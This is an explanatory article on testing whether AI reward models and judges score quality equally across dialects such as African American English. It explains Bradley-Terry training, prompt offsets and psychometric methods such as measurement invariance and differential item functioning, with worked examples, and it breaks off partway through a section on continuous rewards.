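# Testing whether AI reward models measure quality equally across dialects, languages, styles and groups

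## How reward models and AI judges turn text into scores

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which stands in for the quality of the response. An AI judge is a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, prompted to rate a text or choose between two. Developers use both in place of human readers because training and testing a language model takes more judgments than they can afford to buy from people. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, and of one from a strong AI model at under a cent.

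These scores influence what language models learn to write and which models look best in comparisons. Researchers have begun to study whether the scores measure quality equally well across dialects, languages, styles and groups of people. Some of their tools come from educational testing, where examiners have long asked whether a test question is equally hard for equally able students from different backgrounds.

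### Training on chosen and rejected responses

Most reward models are built from language models. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, it computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, which it normally uses to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually add a small layer that converts the list at the last token into a single score, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. This design doesn't separate content from style, so spelling, grammar and length can affect the score along with the facts.

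The training data consist of comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The dataset labels the first response "chosen" and the second "rejected". The labels do not record why the first was preferred, which could have been for its advice, its tone or both.

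In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two datasets of such pairs, one with 270,000 pairs and the other with 80,000. The preferences in the larger dataset came from an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a reward model trained on it can learn the judge's biases as well as its sound judgments.

To learn from pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. Write y1 for the chosen response and y0 for the rejected one. The probability that a labeler prefers y1 is then

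P(y1 preferred to y0) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any difference in scores into the range from 0 to 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of the loss

−log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)).

Suppose the reward model gives the polite email 2.0 and the curt advice 1.0. The difference is 1, so the probability of the actual choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training on this pair would change the model's weights much more. With a difference of 3 in favor of the polite email, the loss is only about 0.05, and the pair barely changes the weights.

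As Lambert notes, only the difference between the two scores in a pair matters. Adding 100 to scores of 2 and 1 gives 102 and 101, which still differ by 1. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a model could also add a different amount, or prompt offset, to the scores for each prompt, such as 5 for one and -3 for another, without changing the loss. Zeng and colleagues state the general result that no unique reward function fits the preference data best unless the score of some reference response is known beforehand. In practice, one network scores every prompt with the same weights, so the offsets are unlikely to be extreme, but nothing in the loss corrects them. Scores of 2.0 for an answer about tax law and 1.0 for an answer about cooking therefore do not show that the tax answer is better.

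Scores from different reward models are even harder to compare. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had to rescale the score gaps of eight reward models before comparing them in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*.

"Chosen" also means only that a response was the better of the two, and both may be good or both bad. Labelers often record how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but the usual practice is to keep only which response they preferred. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

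### AI judges

An AI judge needs only a prompt, with no preference training of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) includes prompts of the two main kinds, pairwise and pointwise. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which the designers were apparently worried could affect the verdict. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one assistant's answer and rates it from 1 to 10. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a listwise form for judging more than two texts at once.

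The wording of a judge's prompt sets what counts as quality. In one pointwise prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must rate a response with a whole number from 0 to 100, considering its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Clarity there includes being easy to understand, which depends on the reader. The variety of English in a response could therefore affect its rating without anyone intending it.

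According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters most for absolute judgments, such as grading student work against a rubric. The scoring method also limits what a test of equal treatment can detect. Pointwise scoring gives each text its own number, so a researcher can compare the scores of two groups of texts directly. A pairwise judge only picks a winner, so if it marks down a dialect, the bias will show when a text in that dialect is compared with an equally good text in another variety, but may never show when both texts are in the same dialect.

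Neither kind of scorer is clearly more accurate. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests built for reward models. In mid-2025 results from Malik and colleagues, a reward model scored highest, at 84.1 out of 100, but a language model trained specifically to judge scored 82.1, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5.

Lambert also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data have low noise and high bias. The distinction matters here because averaging many judgments reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. The rule may understate human bias, though, since labelers can also share prejudices, quite possibly including prejudices about dialect.

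### What people do with the scores

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard formula given by Song and colleagues maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. If the reward model overvalues some feature of style, the language model will tend to adopt it.

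Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of the scores that does not change the model's weights. The system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring responses. This method, called rejection sampling, typically uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

Scores can also be used to filter a whole dataset, where prompt offsets start to matter. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt leaves one per prompt. Keeping the five best overall, which here means every response scoring at least 0.7, leaves two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose responses score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. If those four scores were all 0.2 too low for a reason unrelated to quality, correcting them would bring two of the responses up to the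 0.7 threshold, but the best response to the fifth prompt would stay the same. This kind of error therefore doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, but it can cause filtering to remove an entire topic or way of writing from a dataset.

Finally, evaluators use scores to rank models. A judge compares two models' outputs on many prompts, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge favours one style, it will raise the win rates of models that write in that style.

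### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response known to be better. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

The difficulty lies in knowing which response is better. Older test sets relied on labelers' preferences, and because labelers disagree with each other, accuracy on those sets tops out at between 60 and 70 per cent. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. Their dataset has 2,985 items, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response:

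| Section | Items | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | an answer from a strong model and one from a weak model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | a good answer and a plausible one that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal and a harmful answer, or a useful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code or mathematics and a version with an error |

The best open model at the time scored 96.9 per cent on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

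Many later studies start from these items and change one thing about them. As Malik and colleagues describe, RM-Bench varies style and length, ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench translates the items into other languages. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) removed the programming items and converted the remaining 1,843 into another dialect of English. Using a shared dataset makes such studies easier to compare, but the dataset's limits also apply to all of them.

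High accuracy does not guarantee good results in every use. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and found that scores on their own benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench, correlated strongly with the results (0.87). In reinforcement learning, which they tried with 17 reward models, the benchmark separated poor reward models from decent ones but was not informative beyond that. A proof by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, gives a reason to expect a difference of this kind. It shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

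A more basic problem is that accuracy can miss unequal treatment. If a reward model takes two points off every response in a certain dialect, and both responses in each test pair are in that dialect, the deductions cancel and accuracy does not change. Ordinary accuracy also doesn't cover equally good responses, since every pair needs a winner. The successor benchmark covers them in a small section called Ties, which has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well there, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. "Red" and "green" can get different scores, but the difference should be small. However, Ties compares different correct answers and doesn't test how scores change when the same answer is written in different kinds of language.

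### Dialects and what preference data contain

A dialect is a variety of a language used in a region or by a social group, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The standard variety, which schools and publishers favour, is also a dialect. African American English (AAE) is a variety that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Some researchers call it African American Language and use "White Mainstream English" for Standard American English (SAE).

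The differences between AAE and SAE follow rules. AAE speakers can leave out "is" where SAE speakers could shorten it, so "she's at work" may become "she at work", but they keep it at the end of "I know where she is". An unchanging "be" marks habit, so "she be working" means that she works regularly, whether or not she is working now. Researchers have written programs that use some of these rules to convert text. In the data of Mire and colleagues, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?", which a reader who knows only SAE may take for carelessness.

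Preference data probably contain little AAE. Mire and colleagues point out that AAE is scarce in language technology datasets generally, that the people who label preferences are often unrepresentative of the people who use the models, and that developers publish little about who the labelers are. They also ran a dialect detector on RewardBench and found minimal features of AAE. Much of the text in preference pairs comes from language models, which mostly write SAE unless a user prompts them to do otherwise. A reward model may therefore have to score AAE responses by extrapolating from comparisons between SAE texts. Where AAE did appear in the training data, some labelers may have judged it rude or wrong and marked it down, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits the reward model to those choices too.

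That is only a reason to suspect unequal treatment, which experiments with matched texts have since tested. A lower score for a response in African American English (AAE) isn't enough to show unequal treatment, because the response might really be worse. Quality can't be observed directly, so any test must first establish that two responses are equally good, then check whether the scorer treats them alike.

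## What it means to measure quality equally

Examiners faced the same problem in the 1960s. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon questioned whether the tests these institutions used were fair to Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces how researchers then tried to define bias precisely enough to measure it.

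### Two definitions of a biased test

T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. A test is biased for a group if predictions based on its scores are consistently too high or too low for members of that group. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, a college admission test, with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

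Other researchers looked for bias in individual test questions, called items. In 1968 Cleary and Hilton checked whether particular items were unusually hard for students of one race or economic background. In 1979 Scheuneman defined an unbiased item as one that people of equal ability are equally likely to answer correctly, whatever group they belong to. An item that fails this condition shows differential item functioning, or DIF.

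Cleary's definition is about predicting an outcome from a score, while Scheuneman's is about predicting a score from ability. The two can disagree when scores contain random error and the groups differ in average ability. Suppose the quality of essays is normally distributed in two schools, with an average of 6 in school A, an average of 4 in school B, and a variance of 1 in each. One examiner marks all the essays without favouritism, but makes random, normally distributed errors that also have a variance of 1. Equally good essays have the same chance of any given mark, so Scheuneman's condition holds. But an essay marked 5 has an expected quality of 5.5 if it comes from school A, because the error probably lowered its mark, and 4.5 if it comes from school B, because the error probably raised it. A single rule for predicting quality from marks would therefore underrate school A's essays on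 average, so Cleary's condition fails.

Scheuneman's question, applied to reward models, is whether equally good responses get equal scores. Cleary's question matters more to someone who already has a score and wants to know how much to trust it.

Nancy Cole, who had proposed a rival definition of fairness in 1973, concluded in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no agreed way to determine whether a test is fair. Differential item functioning (DIF) has been more successful, perhaps because its scope is narrower. Test designers still use it to find suspicious items, which they then examine and sometimes remove.

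### Meredith's definition

The general form of the condition comes from a 1993 address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took it from earlier work by Mellenbergh and called it measurement invariance:

F(score | quality, group) = F(score | quality), for every score, quality and group.

F gives the probability that a score is at or below a given value. The equation means that once we know how good a response is, learning its group adds no information about its score.

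The condition covers the whole distribution of scores, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose a reward model gives two groups of equally good responses an average score of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. If the scores are normally distributed, a filter with a cutoff of 7 keeps about 2 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. Meredith makes the same point about job applicants, noting that equally qualified people have different chances of being chosen when the spread differs between groups.

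A finding of invariance also applies only to the groups compared. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when each sex is split by age. Likewise, a reward model could treat AAE and SAE alike overall but not in medical advice.

Because quality is latent, nobody can check the equation directly. Meredith calls invariance an idealisation whose truth "can never be finally established in practice". Researchers instead make assumptions about how scores depend on quality, then test what follows from those assumptions.

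### Intercepts, slopes and levels of invariance

The usual assumption is a straight line. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set it out for AI researchers, and with group labels added it becomes

score = a_g + b_g × quality + error.

The intercept a_g is a fixed amount that every response in group g gains or loses. The slope b_g is how much the score rises when quality rises by one point. The error is whatever else moves the score, with an average of zero. Researchers distinguish levels of invariance by how much of this equation the groups have in common:

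| Level | What must be the same in every group | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which indicators reflect which quality | no comparison of numbers yet |
| Metric | also the slopes | comparing the size of differences within groups |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | comparing average quality between groups |
| Strict | also the variance of the errors | equal chances at any cutoff for equal quality, if errors are normal |

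An indicator is any observed score that depends on the latent quality. Meredith calls the scalar level strong invariance. He argues that people who use tests to make decisions need the strict level. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat the strict level as necessary for comparing countries, though other researchers dispute this.

A difference in intercepts produces uniform DIF. For example, every SAE response might score exactly its quality, while every AAE response scores one point below its quality.

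A difference in slopes produces non-uniform DIF, which is easier to miss. Suppose SAE responses again get scores equal to their quality, but AAE responses get 2 + 0.6 × quality. At a quality of 5, both get 5. At a quality of 2, the AAE response gets 3.2, which is 1.2 points too high, and at a quality of 9 it gets 7.4, which is 1.6 points too low. If average quality is 5 in both groups, their average scores are equal, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. But best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring response, so when the candidates include both dialects, it would tend not to select the best AAE responses.

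### DIF and impact

A difference in average scores can also be correct. Testers call a real difference in average quality impact. If the slope b is the same for both groups, the two parts add up:

average score gap = (difference in intercepts) + b × (difference in average quality).

The first part is DIF and the second is impact. With a slope of 1, a one-point gap could come from a one-point penalty on equally good responses, from responses that really are one point worse, or from any mixture of the two. Impact can also hide DIF. If the AAE responses in a dataset were one point better and the reward model took one point off them, the averages would match. Thorndike, another testing researcher, argued in 1971 that nobody could judge a test's fairness by comparing the average scores of two populations.

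Impact, meaning a real difference in quality, is a practical worry in dialect experiments. A program that converts Standard American English (SAE) into African American English (AAE) may garble a sentence, and a lower score from the reward model is then correct.

Separating DIF from impact also requires deciding what counts as quality. Meredith traces most item bias to secondary traits that the test isn't meant to measure but that affect scores and differ between groups. Suppose a reward model responds to both accuracy and standard spelling. The effect of spelling is DIF if quality means accuracy, but if the prompt asks for a formal letter in SAE, standard spelling is part of quality and the same score gap is at least partly impact. Statistical analysis can't establish which definition is right, so a finding of DIF depends on the researcher's definition.

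### Reward models as items or raters

In a school test, a person with some ability answers an item and gets a mark. When a reward model scores text, we can treat the response as the person, its quality as the ability, and the reward model as the item, since it turns quality into a number. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a version of this to AI judges, treating each wording of the judge's prompt as an item. It leaves DIF analysis of biases such as a preference for longer answers to future work.

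The scorer can also be treated as a rater, like an examiner who marks essays. Raters differ in severity, but a rater who is equally harsh to everyone does not favour any group. Differential rater functioning is harshness or leniency towards one group beyond what the rater's general severity predicts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this idea to AI judges.

As Sühr and colleagues point out, much of the research that applies measurement invariance to language models treats the model as the test taker and a benchmark as the test, whereas a reward model is itself the test. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, uses 6,005 ways of formatting a prompt as its "groups" and examines whether formatting changes how well five language models perform. Such results concern whether benchmarks are fair to models, so they don't show whether a reward model is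 fair to the texts it scores.

### Why one score is not enough

School tests have many items, so a tester can estimate a student's ability from the other items and then check one item against that estimate. Most reward models give each response a single number, so a tester has no other items to check that number against.

Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, explains the difficulty by counting unknowns. Even without an intercept, the straight-line model has four for each group: the slope, the average quality, the variance of quality and the variance of the errors. A set of normally distributed scores provides only two facts, its average and its variance. If a group's scores have an average of 5 and a variance of 1, the slope could be 1, with average quality 5, quality variance 0.8 and error variance 0.2. The slope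 could equally be 0.5, with average quality 10, quality variance 2 and error variance 0.5. Collecting more responses gives more precise estimates of the average and variance of the scores, but doesn't show which explanation is right.

Having several indicators helps because their scores rise and fall together when quality changes. If three scorers rate the same responses and their errors are independent, the covariance between scorers 1 and 2 is b1 × b2 × (variance of quality), and the other pairs follow the same pattern. The part of scorer 1's variance that comes from quality is then

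(cov12 × cov13) / cov23.

With covariances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, this part is 0.8. If scorer 1's slope is set to 1 to fix the units, the other two slopes must be 0.75 and 0.5. A researcher can repeat the calculation for each dialect and compare the slopes.

Bias in the intercepts is harder to detect. If all three scorers take one point off every African American English (AAE) response, all three averages fall, just as they would if the responses were worse. To distinguish these cases, the analysis needs an anchor, a scorer assumed to be free of bias. Adding scorers therefore helps only if at least one lacks the bias, and reward models trained on similar preference data may well share it.

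The extra indicators could come from a reward model that scores different attributes separately, a judge that grades each point of a rubric separately, or a panel of reward models. *ENCORE* (2025) describes reward models of the first kind, which combine their scores with fixed weights. In the first two options, one network produces all the scores, so the scores probably share errors, but the formula above assumes that they don't.

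Human ratings are the main outside measure of quality, but they are noisy. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models filter datasets, estimated the reliability of a single person's ratings in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. The estimates were 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78, depending on the method, where 1 would mean no random error.

Padgett's method for cases with only one item starts from the share of each group that gave each answer, such as "very happy" or "fairly happy". It treats the answers as ranges on an underlying normal scale, with the same cut points for every group. It then estimates each group's position and spread on that scale, using a penalty that shrinks the differences between these estimates. Padgett recommends repeating the analysis with stronger and weaker penalties to see which differences persist. A group stands out if its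 position is about 0.25 standard deviations from the average, enough to move a probability from 50 to 60 per cent, or if its slope differs from the baseline by more than a tenth.

The method was applied to a survey question on happiness asked in many countries. It detected a uniform difference for Indonesia, where answers were higher than expected at every level, and a non-uniform one for India, where answers separated happy and unhappy people less sharply. But Padgett notes that Indonesians may really be happier or may just tend to give higher answers, and one question isn't enough to tell which. Indians may also just vary more in how they answer. Padgett advises against using the method when several items are available. If applied to an AI judge's ratings from 1 to 10, the method could show that AAE responses tend to get lower ratings, but not whether they deserve them.

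An experiment with matched texts avoids this problem by making quality equal from the start. When the same answer appears in two dialects, the impact term is zero and even a single score can reveal DIF, but only if the conversion preserved the answer's quality.

### The prompt offset

Prompt offsets are a further complication, which school tests lack. Write c(x) for an offset added to a reward model r at prompt x:

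r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For a chosen response y1 and a rejected response y0 to the same prompt,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y0) = [r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y0) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y0).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every dataset of such pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for full rankings as well as pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, concludes from this result that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

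The function c can depend on anything in the prompt, including its topic, length, language or dialect. Suppose a user asks the same question in SAE (x_S) and in AAE (x_A), and the same response y scores 3 after the first and 2 after the second. Setting c(x_A) to 1, and c to 0 for every other prompt, gives a reward model with the same training loss and no gap. Setting c(x_A) to 5 instead gives a model that scores y 4 points higher after the AAE prompt. All three models fit the preference data equally well, so a gap between two dialect versions of a prompt may come entirely from c.

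If y_S and y_A are SAE and AAE versions of an answer to the same prompt x, the gap between their scores, r(x, y_S) − r(x, y_A), does not depend on c. Training also adjusts this kind of gap, since pairs that compare the two dialects would push it towards the labelers' preferences. When a study converts both the prompt and the response, the score gap mixes any penalty on the response with an offset. The researcher can remove the offset by comparing margins, which means checking whether a good answer beats a bad one by as much in AAE as in SAE.

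A difference in margins can also come from the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin that best fits a pair of responses is the logarithm of the odds that labelers prefer the better one. If 73 per cent of labelers prefer it in SAE, the margin is about 1. If only 60 per cent prefer it when both responses are in AAE, perhaps because some labelers can't read AAE well, the margin is about 0.4. The reward model would then show non-uniform DIF, with a flatter slope for AAE, just by fitting the labels correctly.

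### Where an offset matters

Most uses that compare responses to the same prompt are safe. Reinforcement learning is less obvious, because it uses the scores themselves. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and β for the strength of the penalty on drifting away from that model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible trained model is

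π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels. For example, if the starting model gives two responses equal probability, β is 1 and the scores are 2 and 1, the best trained model gives the first response a probability of 0.73. With scores of 102 and 101, the answer is still 0.73. The result is about the best possible model, and a real training run may not reach it. Earlier developers did adjust scores to average zero for each prompt, to make the scores less variable during training.

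| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt, including best-of-N and pairwise accuracy | none |
| Best possible model in reinforcement learning | none |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | cancels |
| Comparing average scores on different sets of prompts | adds the difference in average offset |
| Keeping the top share of a dataset, or everything above one cutoff | changes which responses remain |
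| Taking the median or minimum score from a panel of reward models | can change whose score counts |

Fairness studies need care when they compare different sets of prompts. If a researcher averages the scores of responses to AAE prompts and to SAE prompts, any difference in average offset between the two sets looks exactly like uniform DIF.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a problem with taking the lowest score from a panel of reward models. Each model may have its own offset for a prompt, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest offset rather than the one that detected a fault. The paper adds a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes the levels consistent, but only by convention, because two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another would be pulled towards the same level.

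### How much real scores vary between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the share was 34 to 64 per cent for six reward models and about zero for human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45 to 65 per cent for all 18 scorers they tested and 26 per cent for human ratings. For two AI judges from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it was 60 and 55 per cent. The Bradley-Terry derivation does not cover general language models asked for ratings, so their scores must vary between prompts for some other reason.

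This variation affects how many responses a filter keeps. A cutoff that kept 30 per cent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half. For five of the six reward models, it kept 46 to 60 per cent of HelpSteer2. Some of that rise could be impact, a real difference in quality, since the two datasets contain responses from different sources.

Subtracting each prompt's average score to remove the offset also removes impact, the real differences in quality between prompts. In a test on HelpSteer, the average score of 12 separately generated responses to each prompt was subtracted. Rankings within prompts stayed the same, but the responses in the top 30 per cent became worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The original score levels therefore contained information about which prompts had better answers.

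Training on ratings penalises a reward model for getting the levels wrong, because adding c(x) moves its scores away from the ratings and raises the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models from the same starting point, some on ratings and some with Bradley-Terry. The responses kept by the models trained on ratings had an average helpfulness of 3.22, against 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry models, though pairwise accuracy was almost the same (68.1 and 66.8 per cent). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses pairs of responses to different prompts. Training on such pairs would also constrain the levels relative to each other, since c(x) no longer cancels.

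A researcher who has an outside measure of quality can check score levels directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 released reward models and judges in this comparison gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of helpfulness barely differed. For 10 of the 17, the gap in scores was clearly larger than that in human ratings.

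## How a test for differential item functioning works

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) sorts responses by quality, then compares the groups at each quality level. Testers developed most of the methods for exam questions that students get right or wrong, so they are easiest to apply to a reward model used as a filter, which either accepts or rejects each response.

### Groups and the matching variable

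The researcher first chooses a reference group, which serves as the baseline, and a focal group, which the test checks for unequal treatment. In the examples below, SAE responses are the reference group and AAE responses are the focal group. It is best to choose both groups before looking at the scores, since anyone who divides the data in enough ways will eventually find a gap by chance.

The researcher then needs a matching variable, a measure of quality used to identify equally good responses. For an exam question, this is usually the student's total score. For a reward model that gives only one score, it usually has to come from human ratings. If the human raters also mark down AAE, the test will miss any bias that the reward model shares with them.

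The choice of matching variable can change the result. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran a DIF analysis on HarmBench, a set of prompts that test whether language models refuse harmful requests. The examinees were 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, grouped by developer. When the researchers matched models on overall refusal ability, in three bands, 13 of the 398 prompts showed DIF between the two developers. When they then matched models separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one prompt still showed DIF.

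Many of the 13 flags may have come from treating several abilities as one. But narrower matching can also hide real differences. If one developer's models refuse copyright requests unusually often, matching on copyright refusals removes that difference.

Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with openly available ones. The closed models averaged 0.776 and the others 0.507, but no prompt showed DIF. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the gap was anything other than impact.

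### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Suppose a reward model filters 300 responses in each dialect, and human raters have judged each response to be of low, middle or high quality. The numbers are invented:

| Human-rated quality | SAE accepted | AAE accepted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 (20%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 1.83 |
| Middle | 50 of 100 (50%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 1.78 |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 138 of 200 (69%) | 1.80 |
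| All | 150 of 300 (50%) | 162 of 300 (54%) | 0.85 |

The reward model accepts a larger share of AAE responses than of SAE responses overall, but a smaller share at every quality level. The overall share is larger for AAE only because two-thirds of the AAE responses are high quality, compared with one-third of the SAE responses.

The odds of acceptance are the number accepted divided by the number rejected. For low-quality responses, they are 20/80 = 0.25 in SAE and 6/44 = 0.14 in AAE, so the odds are 1.83 times as high in SAE. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the odds ratios from all the levels into one:

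α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

At each level, A and B are the numbers of SAE responses accepted and rejected, C and D are the corresponding counts for AAE, and N is the total. The top of the fraction is 5.87 + 10.67 + 16.53 = 33.07 and the bottom is 3.20 + 6.00 + 9.20 = 18.40. The common odds ratio is therefore about 1.80, where 1 would mean equal treatment.

To check whether chance could explain this, the test compares the number of SAE responses accepted at each level with the number expected if dialect made no difference. The expected numbers are 17.3, 45.3 and 72.7, so the reward model accepted 14.7 more SAE responses than expected. The test statistic is

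(14.67 − 0.5)² / 26.41 = 7.6,

where 26.41 is the variance that chance alone would produce and 0.5 is a standard correction for working with whole numbers. If dialect made no difference, a value this large would turn up in about 0.6 per cent of samples.

### Effect sizes

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so testers also classify its size. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs many American exams, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

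Δ = −2.35 × ln(α).

In the example, Δ is −1.38, and the minus sign means that the difference is against the focal group. The usual categories ignore the sign:

| Category | Size of Δ | Odds ratio against the focal group | Focal acceptance where reference acceptance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | below 1 | below 1.53 | above 40% |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | 35 to 40% |
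| C, large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | 35% or below |

The reward model's treatment of AAE therefore counts as moderate DIF.

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, tested these categories and several alternatives on about a million simulated exams. With samples of 10,000 and very strong DIF in a few items, significance tests also flagged 44 per cent of the fair items. The size categories correctly classed all of these false alarms as negligible. They are still rough, though, as the delta scale put only 59 per cent of the items with DIF in the right category.

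Different measures of size can also give different results. Another common measure is the average gap in acceptance, weighted by the number of responses at each quality level. In the example, the gaps are 8, 14 and 11 percentage points, and the weighted average is 11. That is large under the older cutoffs of 5 and 10 points. Cichrová and colleagues propose cutoffs of 8.4 and 11.6 points instead, which make it moderate, the same classification that delta gives.

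Different measures can still disagree under the new cutoffs. In a survey of adolescent health, 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping more often than 11-year-olds with the same overall level of symptoms. This difference counts as negligible, moderate or large depending on the measure. Researchers should therefore choose the measure in advance and report the actual acceptance rates.

### Logistic regression and crossing patterns

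The Mantel-Haenszel method averages over quality levels, so it can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose the filter accepts 20, 50 and 80 of 100 SAE responses at the three levels, as before, but 35, 50 and 65 of 100 AAE responses. It accepts too many poor AAE responses and too few good ones. The odds ratios are 0.46, 1 and 2.15, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1. The overall acceptance rate is also 50 per cent in both dialects.

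Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log-odds of acceptance as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1 × quality + β2 × group + β3 × quality × group,

where P is the probability of acceptance and group is 0 for SAE and 1 for AAE. The coefficient β2 measures uniform DIF and β3 measures non-uniform DIF. To test for non-uniform DIF, the researcher fits the model with and without β3 and checks whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. If it doesn't, the researcher drops β3 and tests β2 in the same way.

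With quality coded as −1, 0 and 1, the original example gives β2 = −0.59 and β3 close to zero. Multiplying β2 by 2.35 gives −1.38, the same delta as before. In the crossing example, β2 is zero and β3 is −0.77, about 3.3 times its standard error. The log-odds of acceptance rise by 1.39 per quality level in SAE but by only 0.62 in AAE.

Non-uniform DIF is harder to detect than uniform DIF. Across the simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, many with small samples, logistic regression missed 47 per cent of items with non-uniform DIF, compared with 24 per cent of items with uniform DIF. The researchers advise against estimating the size of non-uniform DIF from samples smaller than 500.

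### Continuous rewards and pairwise choices

Turning a reward into "accept" or "reject" discards information. If the full scores are available, a linear regression can use them:

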